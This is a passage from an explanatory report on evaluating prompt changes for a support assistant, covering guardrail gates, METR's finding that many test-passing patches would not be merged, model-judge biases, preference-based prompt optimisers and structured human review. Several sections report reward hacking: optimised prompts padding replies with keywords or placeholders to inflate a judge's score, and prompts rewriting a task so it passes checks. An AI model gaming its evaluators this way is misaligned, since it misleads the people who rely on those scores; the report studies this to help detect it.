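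Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect a real conflict between accuracy and passing the gate. Even with 1,024 tokens, prompts from gated searches scored lower than those from ungated ones and produced less written reasoning. Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately. If reasoning does help, a developer could keep it and have ordinary code remove it before the next program reads the reply.

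### A gate with several requirements

Spotify has a similar problem when it tests changes to its app. A change could increase the time people spend on music but reduce their time on podcasts. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a rule that requires at least one *success metric* to improve and every *guardrail metric* to be non-inferior within its own margin.

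Applied to prompts, with one success metric, the rule becomes

$$\text{accept } c' \iff L_s>0\ \text{ and }\ U_j<\delta_j\ \text{ for every requirement } j$$

Here $L_s$ is the lower confidence limit for the gain in score, $U_j$ is the upper confidence limit for the net regression on requirement $j$, and $\delta_j$ is the margin for that requirement. In the example with four requirements and 400 tickets, if each margin is 3 points, a harmless edit has about a 98% chance of passing all four checks. An edit with a true net regression of 3 points on one requirement has about a 5% chance of passing that check.

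The noise floor helps set the margins. The company can run the incumbent twice and treat the second run as a candidate. If the second run often fails the guardrail checks, the margins are too narrow or the set of tickets is too small.

Adding guardrails makes a good change more likely to be rejected, though it doesn't make it easier for a harmful one to pass, since every change has to pass all of them. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. They correct for this by dividing the acceptable chance of a wrong rejection among all the tests. With four guardrails and one success metric, an overall chance of 20% leaves 4% for each test, which requires nearly twice as many tasks as a single test with an 80% chance of passing. This is a good reason to limit guardrails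 to requirements that someone would miss if a change broke them.

Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric gets significantly worse. With enough data, this would block even a tiny loss well within the metric's margin. A company willing to give up a few links to solve more tickets should leave this condition out.

Han and Kim's results suggest that the company should also count unreadable or cut-off replies, with their own guardrail, before counting violations of each requirement. Otherwise, one token limit that is too low can look like several unrelated failures.

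A hard veto, where a single confirmed failure rejects the candidate, makes sense only if one failure does serious harm. For the support assistant, showing a customer someone else's address would justify a veto, but exceeding a 20-word limit by one word would not. Even a veto gives limited protection against rare failures. If the assistant reveals no addresses in 400 independent test tickets, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75% (the upper 95% limit), or 75 cases a month at 10,000 tickets a month. The company should also restrict which records the assistant can open, so that its safety doesn't depend on the prompt.

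### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to merge

Software projects can show how much a metric leaves out, because they have both automated tests and maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two in its *Research Update* (2025) for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time.

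METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's patches (proposed code changes) by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood, including four that had passed every test. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, compared with 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do the original task. Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

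METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) corrected both weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To account for this inconsistency, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24.2 points below the test pass rate on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

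Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch:

- It didn't fix the reported problem, or the fix had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the last kind is clearly an unscored requirement. When a patch passes but doesn't fix the problem, the tests have failed to measure what they were written to measure. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that a meaningful share of the rejections were for such basic errors. Better tests could catch many of these errors, but they wouldn't make the code less wordy.

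The results also show that a score can improve without much benefit to the people using the code. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many more patches passed the tests, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed but were rejected for poor quality. Across all five models, the test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the difference was only weakly significant and shrank when METR included only the leading models.

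The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may have a smaller gap. The study compared models, not revisions of one prompt, so it doesn't show that optimising a prompt against tests widens the gap. It does show that a gate based only on these tests would accept many patches that the project's reviewers would reject.

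Some of the requirements that a metric misses can become tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the software company Cognition for which maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a change. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. Another limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. The maintainers marked each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, while failing a non-blocker only lowers the score.

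Blockers can cover more than whether the code works. In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would be split between two places. The maintainer had made bypassing the function a blocker. For qualities like readability, which are hard to check with ordinary code, the benchmark uses a language model to grade the patch against written instructions.

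## When is there no usable metric, and can a model judge supply one?

FrontierCode's maintainers wrote down what makes a patch acceptable, which gave a language model criteria to grade against. Nobody at the support company has done this for the bereavement edit, so its engineers would probably say the edit has no metric. People say "no metric" to describe at least five different problems, some easier to fix than others.

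### Five problems called "no metric"

| Problem | Example for the support assistant | Can more work cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is a matter of taste or tone | Whether a condolence sounds kind or mawkish | Partly, because ratings and written criteria capture some of it |
| Experts disagree about what good means | One manager wants the assistant to offer a refund at once, and another wants it to explain the policy first | Only if the disagreement comes from a vague definition |
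| The outcome appears months later | Whether the customer still shops there next year | Yes, by waiting or by finding an early sign that predicts the outcome |
| The harm is too rare to count | The assistant reveals someone else's address | Partly, because harder test cases show how it fails but not how often |
| Nobody has shown that an existing number tracks the aim | The share of customers who click "helpful" | Yes, by checking it, though the number may fail the check |

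Written criteria capture only part of taste. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared models that predict people's choices using only written criteria with a model that had no such restriction. The unrestricted model correctly ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 77.7% of the time in peer-review data. No criteria-based model exceeded 69.4%, whichever judge applied the criteria and however the researchers worded the judge's instructions. The gap was 14 points for upvotes on creative writing.

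Experts can disagree even when they share a rubric. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts rated revised eligibility rules for clinical trials, and their agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer instructions might reduce such disagreement, but if the two managers disagree about what the company owes its customers, someone has to settle the policy before anyone can measure how well the assistant follows it.

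In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) wanted to assess the economic effect of AI. Growth and adoption figures can trail a new technology by years or decades, so the team had professionals compare finished pieces of work instead. These comparisons provide evidence sooner, but the link from better work to economic growth remains an assumption.

Rare failures also make it hard to check a grader. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, had physicians review medical answers that a model judge had already labelled. The first two samples contained too few unsafe answers to show what share the judge would catch. Afrasyab therefore built a third sample of 72 answers, mostly to questions with important details missing. A sample like this can test whether a judge recognises unsafe answers, but it doesn't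 measure how common they are in ordinary use.

An unvalidated number may be the most dangerous of the five, because it looks like a metric. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. A developer who raised that score might therefore have improved the model's reasoning and left its bias unchanged. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites similar evidence from medicine, where high scores on exam questions didn't predict performance on real clinical records.

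### When a number may decide

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation should borrow the methods social scientists have long used to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology. Evaluators would first turn a broad idea into an explicit definition, then build an instrument such as a rubric or a classifier. For example, a "kind" reply to a widow might be defined as one that acknowledges the death, avoids cheerful phrases and doesn't ask her to repeat herself. People who know nothing about language models can debate that definition.

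Wallach and colleagues then list several kinds of evidence that an instrument works, including whether it agrees with other validated measures and whether it predicts related events. They consider a comparison with labelled examples too narrow on its own, and they want the instrument checked again whenever someone uses it in a new context. For a gate, these ideas suggest three requirements:

1. The number ranks known good versions above known bad ones.
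2. It agrees with people about the difference between two versions, as well as about single outputs.
3. It still agrees with them after something has been optimised against it.

The first check takes little effort: the company can damage its own prompt on purpose, for instance by telling the assistant to joke with bereaved customers, and see whether the score falls. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a score that would have failed this check. An optimiser was revising the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The model stopped returning ratings, so the scoring code filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the placeholder.

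The second requirement is easy to miss. Suppose a person and a model judge both rate the tone of six replies out of ten:

| Ticket | Person, old prompt | Person, new prompt | Judge, old prompt | Judge, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Return date | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Customs dispute | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Across the six replies, the judge's ratings and the person's have a correlation of 0.92, but the judge picks the wrong prompt on every ticket. The correlation reflects agreement about which tickets are difficult, which doesn't help in choosing between prompts.

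Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 user requests, and Landesberg compared its scores with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies but only 0.27 among replies to the same request. Choosing the reply GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

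Optimisation makes the third requirement necessary. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. If $q(c)$ is the average quality of version $c$ and $b(c)$ is the average bias in its favour, the measured difference between two versions is

$$J(c')-J(c)=\big[q(c')-q(c)\big]+\big[b(c')-b(c)\big]+\text{noise}$$

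A judge that gives every reply half a point too much does no harm here, because the error cancels when two versions are compared, but one that overrates long replies favours whichever version writes more. Scoring more tickets reduces the noise but not this bias. An optimiser keeps any edit that raises the judge's score $J$, so it can collect edits that raise the bias $b$ while quality $q$ stays the same or falls. The company can check for this by having people rate outputs from before and after the search. If the judge's score has risen and theirs hasn't, the judge's score no longer tracks what the company wants to improve.

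### How model judges grade

A *model judge* is a language model that grades or compares outputs. With a rubric, it checks whether a single reply meets each criterion, and code adds up the results. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two replies to the same request.

Pairwise comparison suits a gate, where the choice is between two versions. In Landesberg's experiment, replies that GPT-5 scored separately often tied because it used only about 20 different values. When it compared replies side by side on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 deliberately easy ones, which made both shares look better. A comparison also can't show whether the winner is good enough, because both replies may be bad.

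Rubrics give more detail, but judges apply them loosely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted about 53,000 cases in which a judge had credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In the most common kind, the criterion required two things and the reply contained only one. Judges also overlook omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a judge on AI-written clinical notes with facts left out. The judge caught 21 of 131 omissions, and 22 after GEPA had optimised its prompt. With a second judge prompt, the number caught fell from 17 to 11 after optimisation.

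Wahi also had little success with rewording. Four rounds of changes to the code-quality rubric never raised exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Keeping the rubric the same but making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The comparison covers 54 code directories, and a model had produced the reference ratings for 39 of them, so the figures mostly measure agreement with a model rather than with people.

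### Order, length and a judge's own outputs

Many model judges change their verdict when the two replies swap places. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies in both orders. Depending on the judge, 11% to 22% of the pairs got inconsistent verdicts. Running both orders and counting a conflict as a tie removes most of this bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

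Length is harder to correct for, because a longer reply is sometimes better. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training against a rubric mainly improved completeness, while conciseness and factual correctness declined. Most of the rubrics' criteria rewarded replies for including something, so adding text was a good way to raise the score. For the support assistant, a length limit or a criterion that penalises repetition would make padding less effective.

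Judges may also favour text from their own model family. In Han and Kim's study, three of the five judges favoured their own provider's models more than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its provider's models less than the voters did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, so a judge from another company isn't necessarily neutral. A general preference for one model should mostly cancel out when both prompts run on that model, but it matters more when the candidate also changes the model.

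### How closely judges agree with experts

GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For a public subset of 220 tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because writing style could reveal a model, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

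Patwardhan and colleagues score the model's work as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two graders give scores $H$ and $A$, their agreement is the average of $1-|H-A|$. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. A coin flip would score 50%, so the experts were 20.8 points above chance and the grader was 15.7 points above it. The grader also did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

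Newer studies report agreement ranging from modest to almost perfect. *MKA* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for professional tasks with factual rubric items, such as whether a computed value is within tolerance. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports.

| Study | What the graders judged | Agreement between experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
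|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work, compared in pairs | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *MKA* | Factual rubric items | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Research reports, compared in pairs | 58% | 68% |
| *RECITE* | Trial eligibility rules, rated 0 to 4 | 0.53 to 0.82 (kappa) | 0.69 (kappa) |

Model judges do best on factual items, where experts hardly disagree and ordinary code could do some of the checking. On the research reports, the judge agreed with individual experts more often than they agreed with each other, because it usually sided with the majority. There were only ten pairs, so the 95% interval for its agreement is wide, from 54% to 80%.

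Good agreement on one set of outputs doesn't establish how well a judge measures the effect of a prompt change. Afrasyab tested this with a new prompt that told four models to list the evidence they had and lacked, and to avoid a firm diagnosis if they lacked too much. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the measured rate of unsafe overconfidence across 1,200 pairs of answers fell by 24.7 points, from 49.3% to 24.7%. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, it fell by only 13.1 points on the same answers.

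The physicians' reviews suggest why the two judges differed. GPT-5.4-nano flagged every answer that the physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of those they considered safe. If its false-alarm rate were the same for every kind of answer, it would have flagged at least 45% of the new prompt's answers, but it flagged only 24.7%. The rate must therefore vary with the kind of answer, which makes the size of the measured gain unreliable. The improvement was probably real, since both judges found one.

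The new prompt also reduced correct diagnoses on cases with enough information to make one, which the safety score didn't measure. The rate of correct diagnoses on these cases fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate fell by 58 points, while GPT-5.5's barely fell.

A second model judge can add little. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a clear winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22, and both were wrong about the same one. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on seven of those. Counting only the verdicts that Luna shared with Haiku removed most of Luna's mistakes but left verdicts on only eight pairs. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with the voters less than Haiku did. The voters were ordinary users, so this doesn't show that Haiku is the more accurate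 judge. But a company can't choose a judge by size or price alone, and has to compare the candidates' verdicts with its own people's ratings.

A panel's majority vote can even overrule a judge that is correct. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), one physician found that the model had avoided the patient's request in 5% of 95 simulated consultations, and another found 11%. Three model judges, deciding by majority vote, found none, because two of them never used the "avoided" label and outvoted the third, which used it about as often as the physicians.

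### After optimisation against a judge

The clearest case of a prompt optimised to exploit a flaw in its judge comes from Wahi's contract-review system. A model judge compared the assistant's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of those words. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant became no better at finding faulty clauses. This field report relies on single runs of small test suites, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

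Other evidence on prompts is less direct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), software optimised prompts to elicit harmful answers. People's ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat, but the model judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts optimised for a lenient judge of legal answers did better with a strict judge than prompts optimised for a strict judge did with a lenient one. Part of what an optimiser learns is therefore specific to its judge.

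Mahmoud and colleagues followed the process in more detail, though they trained a model's weights instead of revising a prompt. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the scores it gave kept rising while those given by three stronger models levelled off. On medical questions, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge newly credited early in training, and 65% at the end. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

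But even the better judge didn't solve the problem. Strong models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong models grading overall quality without it preferred the original. The rubric had left out things that mattered. All of these graders were models, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have preferred. A prompt search also tries far fewer changes than training does, so it has fewer chances to find a judge's weaknesses.

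### Optimising from preferences

Some optimisers need no score at all. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, start with a prompt and a written description of good output, and repeat four steps:

1. Pick two prompts at random from the pool and run both.
2. Have a model compare the outputs with the description, choose a winner and explain what the loser got wrong. It doesn't see the prompts, so it can't reward a prompt for good intentions.
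3. Have another model rewrite the losing prompt using that explanation.
4. Add the rewrite to the pool.

On nine reasoning tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5% when the comparing model was given the correct answers, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%). Without the answers, it averaged 83.9%, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary prompt with three worked examples. The loss was largest on a task about ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy fell from 81.8% to 67.7%, probably because the comparing model couldn't identify the right answers.

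These results don't show that preferences can replace a metric. PrefPO chooses the final prompt by its validation score when a task has a validation set, as these nine did, so even the runs without training answers apparently used correct answers to make the final choice. In a second experiment, on following precise instructions, PrefPO used automatic checks to choose each final prompt. The bereavement edit has no correct answers or automatic checks to use in this way.

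That second experiment also produced prompts that changed the task to make passing easier. One request required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. A model judge flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's for such changes, but it also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the rates themselves. Sixteen people rated how readable and maintainable a few of the prompts were, but nobody rated the outputs. The raters preferred PrefPO's prompts, though their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

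*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes SPO, which also has a model compare the outputs of two prompts without reference answers. SPO uses the current best output to guide the next rewrite.

Choosing which prompts to compare becomes a problem in a large pool, since 50 prompts make 1,225 pairs. *Duelling* methods use the results so far to pick the next pair, so they make few comparisons involving prompts that keep losing. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) does this with a model judge. Its prompts still beat SPO's when judges from other model families scored the outputs, so it is less likely that they had merely adapted to one judge. An earlier method, POHF, has people make the comparisons.

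| Method | Who compares the outputs | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| POHF | People | A pool of prompts and all the comparisons |
| SPO | A model | Sample requests and a description of the task |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | A model | Sample requests and instructions for the judge |
| PrefPO | A model | A starting prompt and a description of good output |

*PromptOps* (2026) notes that the duelling method that uses a model judge is only as good as its judge, and the same is true of SPO and PrefPO. People therefore have to check that the judge's choices match their own. They don't have to label every case, because some optimisers select uncertain and varied ones for them to label.

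For the bereavement edit, PrefPO could turn "brief, sincere and never cheerful" into a dozen wordings. The company's staff would still have to write that description, compare some of the replies themselves, and decide whether the winning version's replies are fit to send to a widow.

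## How should people review a change that has no score?

People are often bad at predicting the effects of a change. If the staff reviewed the bereavement edit the quickest way, by reading the new instructions and agreeing that they sound kinder, they would have to predict how the edit would change the assistant's replies before shipping it.

### How well people predict what a change will do

The longest records come from online experiments, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas in Microsoft's experiments helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, list success rates from 33% at Microsoft to 8% for Airbnb's search. The median is about 10%, and nearly all of these ideas had already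 passed a round of prioritisation, as Kohavi (2024) notes in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*. Companies also overlook good ideas. Bing took months to try a simple change to its ads that was worth over $100 million a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on such experiments.

A low success rate among ideas doesn't prove that people predict badly, since they could correctly expect most ideas to fail. GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* makes this objection and reports that people picked the winning page in about 59% of 70,149 guesses. But if the new page won most of the published tests, people could beat 50% by always picking it. In GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, over 100 professionals got the direction of the effect right about 64% of the time. Ten of the 13 effects were positive, so always guessing "positive" would probably have done at least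 as well.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), Dooskin removed that shortcut by choosing 25 tests that the old page had won and 25 that the new page had. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Dooskin's company sells software that predicts such tests, so it benefits if experts look weak, but the balanced design makes this the fairer measurement. AI researchers did no better in their own field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), five specialists voted on which of two research ideas was more successful, and the majority was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs.

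*Neural Transparency* (2025) studied prompts in a setting close to the bereavement edit. In the study, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support and predicted how it would behave. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging and honest it would be, and underestimated how much it would flatter. Still, people who expected more empathy tended to get more (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers measured these traits from activity inside a small model and didn't score its replies, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

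Reviewers should therefore see replies from both versions, so they can judge which is kinder without having to predict the effect of the change. Reading the prompt can also mislead them, because a model may not follow it, as happened with the JSON instruction in Han and Kim's experiments.

Casual reading of outputs isn't enough either. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people wrote a prompt for rating the sentiment of tweets and revised it at least four times, looking at the model's labels after each version. They had no answer key until the end, when each person labelled 50 tweets by hand. After four revisions, the model's labels matched the person's more often than at the start for nine people and less often for ten. Average agreement went from 54.2% to 55.3%. Some of the individual changes are probably noise, since a single tweet shifts a person's result by two percentage points, but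 the study gives little reason to trust a casual look at a few outputs.

### A review of the bereavement edit

A structured review could go like this:

1. State the aim and what would sink the edit. The company wants a bereaved customer to get a reply that briefly acknowledges the death and tells her what to do next. It decides that a reply is unacceptable if it offers condolences to someone who isn't bereaved, comments on religion, or leaves out a step needed to close the account.
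2. Choose the inputs. Staff search the archive for 25 ordinary messages about a death and add 15 hard or risky ones. These include a fraudster trying to close someone else's account, a customer who mentions a death only in passing, and a woman asking about "my husband's late order".
3. Produce the replies. Both versions answer all 40 messages with the same model and settings. The company keeps the first reply from each, because picking the best of several would hide failures that customers would see.
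4. Hide which version wrote which reply. Someone outside the review removes the labels and puts the new version on the left in a random half of the pairs. The condolences would give the new version away to anyone who had read the edit, so the company picks reviewers who haven't.
5. Have several suitable people judge separately. Two experienced support agents and a worker from a bereavement charity each choose the better reply in every pair, mark any reply that is unacceptable, and write a sentence explaining each decision. The engineer who wrote the edit doesn't vote.
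6. Settle disagreements. The majority decides which reply wins a pair. If only one reviewer marks a reply as unacceptable, all three discuss it, still without knowing which version wrote it. The company keeps the original votes.
7. Apply a decision rule that the company wrote down before anyone saw a reply.

A third person can also settle disagreements between reviewers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), two experienced tutors judged whether each of 216 replies to a student was correct, and a learning scientist decided the cases where they disagreed.

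Suppose the new version wins 26 of the 40 pairs and loses 14, which gives a $p$ of about 0.04 on the exact test. But one reviewer has marked two of the new version's replies as unacceptable, and the others agree after discussion. One reply offers condolences to the woman with the late order, whose husband is alive. The other tells a widower that his wife is "in a better place". Reviewers found some of the old replies tactless but none unacceptable.

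| Rule written beforehand | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The new version wins more than half of the pairs | 26 of 40 | Accept |
| The new version wins, with $p$ below 0.05 | $p\approx0.04$ | Accept |
| No reply from the new version is unacceptable | 2 unacceptable replies | Reject |

A majority rule counts how many pairs are better and ignores how bad the worst replies are. A pair in which the new reply is slightly warmer counts as much as one in which it mistakenly consoles a woman for the death of a man who is still alive. A veto ignores how many replies improved, so it would reject an edit that improved 38 and spoiled two. If the old version had produced five unacceptable replies, rejecting the new one because of two would leave customers worse off, so a veto should take the old version's failures into account.

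The company should choose between these rules before the review, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one that gives the result it wants. For this edit, a veto is reasonable, because keeping the old prompt for another week does little harm and both faults look easy to fix. The engineer can tell the assistant to offer condolences only when the customer says that someone has died, and to avoid remarks about an afterlife. The next review should include the two failed messages and new ones, since the engineer has now seen the first 40.

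A veto also needs confirmation from more than one person. Suppose each reviewer wrongly marks 1% of acceptable replies. Three reviewers reading 40 new replies make 120 judgements, so the chance of at least one false mark is about 70%, and a rule that let a single mark veto the edit would reject most harmless changes. If two of the three had to mark the same reply independently, the chance of a false veto would fall to about 1%. The discussion in step 6 is a compromise that gives a lone reviewer who has noticed a real problem a chance to convince the others.

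### Measuring how far reviewers agree

If reviewers often disagree, the result may depend on who happened to take part. The share of pairs on which two people agree is a poor guide, because they would sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one picks each option. Suppose two of the reviewers voted like this:

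| | Second reviewer prefers new | Second reviewer prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer prefers new | 20 | 6 |
| First reviewer prefers old | 6 | 8 |

The two reviewers agree on 28 of the 40 pairs, so $p_o=0.70$. Each prefers the new version 65% of the time, so by chance they would both pick it in $0.65\times0.65$ of pairs and both pick the old one in $0.35\times0.35$, which gives $p_e=0.545$. Kappa is then $(0.70-0.545)/(1-0.545)$, or about 0.34. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so 70% agreement here is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

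Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. In one of Dooskin's experiments, a model judge predicted the winners of 33 tests, 31 of which the new page had won. The judge was right 75.8% of the time, but its kappa was −0.10 because it was wrong all six times it picked the old page.

A high kappa only shows that reviewers agree. The 15 practitioners who did no better than chance at predicting winning pages had an average kappa of 0.53 with one another, apparently because they shared mistaken beliefs about what works. The company should ask its reviewers which reply is kinder or clearer, which they can judge from the text. If it asked which reply would keep more customers, they might agree and still be wrong.

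### Ratings, choices, rubrics and open reading

Besides choosing between replies, reviewers can rate each one on a scale or check it against a rubric. In *open reading*, reviewers read complete conversations without a fixed list of faults, note every fault in their own words, and then group the notes into types of failure. In a *Delphi* process, panel members answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds.

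Several recent studies measured how well raters agreed with each other. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had three people rate the same 300 items on a scale. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two replies were. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts choose between the two research reports in each of 5,651 pairs. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gave three people a comparison protocol with four criteria. *UDHRBench* (2026) had two people label replies about human rights as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned.

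| Method | Study | Agreement between people (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | *M-GATE* | 0.67 to 0.72, with identical ratings 46% to 53% of the time |
| Rating scale | *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* | 0.61 for similar form, 0.33 for similar meaning |
| Choice between two | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 0.43, with the same choice 71.4% of the time |
| Choice between two, with set criteria | *Enhancing LLM Metacognition* | 0.67 to 0.77 |
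| Rubric with three defined labels | *UDHRBench* | 0.80, with the same label 81.9% of the time |
| Open reading | – | No comparable figure, because readers write different lists and don't judge the same points |
| Delphi | – | Hard to interpret, because the rounds are meant to bring people closer together |

The table doesn't show which method is best, because the tasks and measures differ. Some figures give partial credit for near misses on a scale. The *UDHRBench* labellers had also written the questions, which probably made it easier to agree. In one study, experts who compared research reports agreed more about law (0.50) than about the arts (0.35), so reviewers of a condolence should expect to disagree fairly often.

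For a fairer comparison of methods, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. Their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was:

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
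| Mark the errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Seeing both versions together helped, though only slightly when translators chose between them without marking errors. One reason it helped is that a translator who sees one text at a time may mark an error in it and overlook the same error in the other. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time, and 67% when they saw both together. Choosing without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues had deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality.

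*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that people were faster and more consistent when comparing captions than when rating them, but that experiment had only eight participants.

For the bereavement edit, the best main question asks reviewers to choose between two replies, for the same reasons as with a model judge. Reviewers can also separately mark any reply that is unacceptable. Open reading beforehand helps show what goes wrong in these conversations. Delphi rounds suit questions of policy, such as how soon the assistant may ask for a death certificate. The panel's first answers are worth recording separately, because members may agree in later rounds by giving way to the group.

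### Criteria that change during the review

A company can't always list in advance everything that would make a reply unacceptable. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched people grade a model's outputs and found that the participants needed criteria to grade but worked them out by grading. Several added a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output. The researchers called this *criteria drift*.

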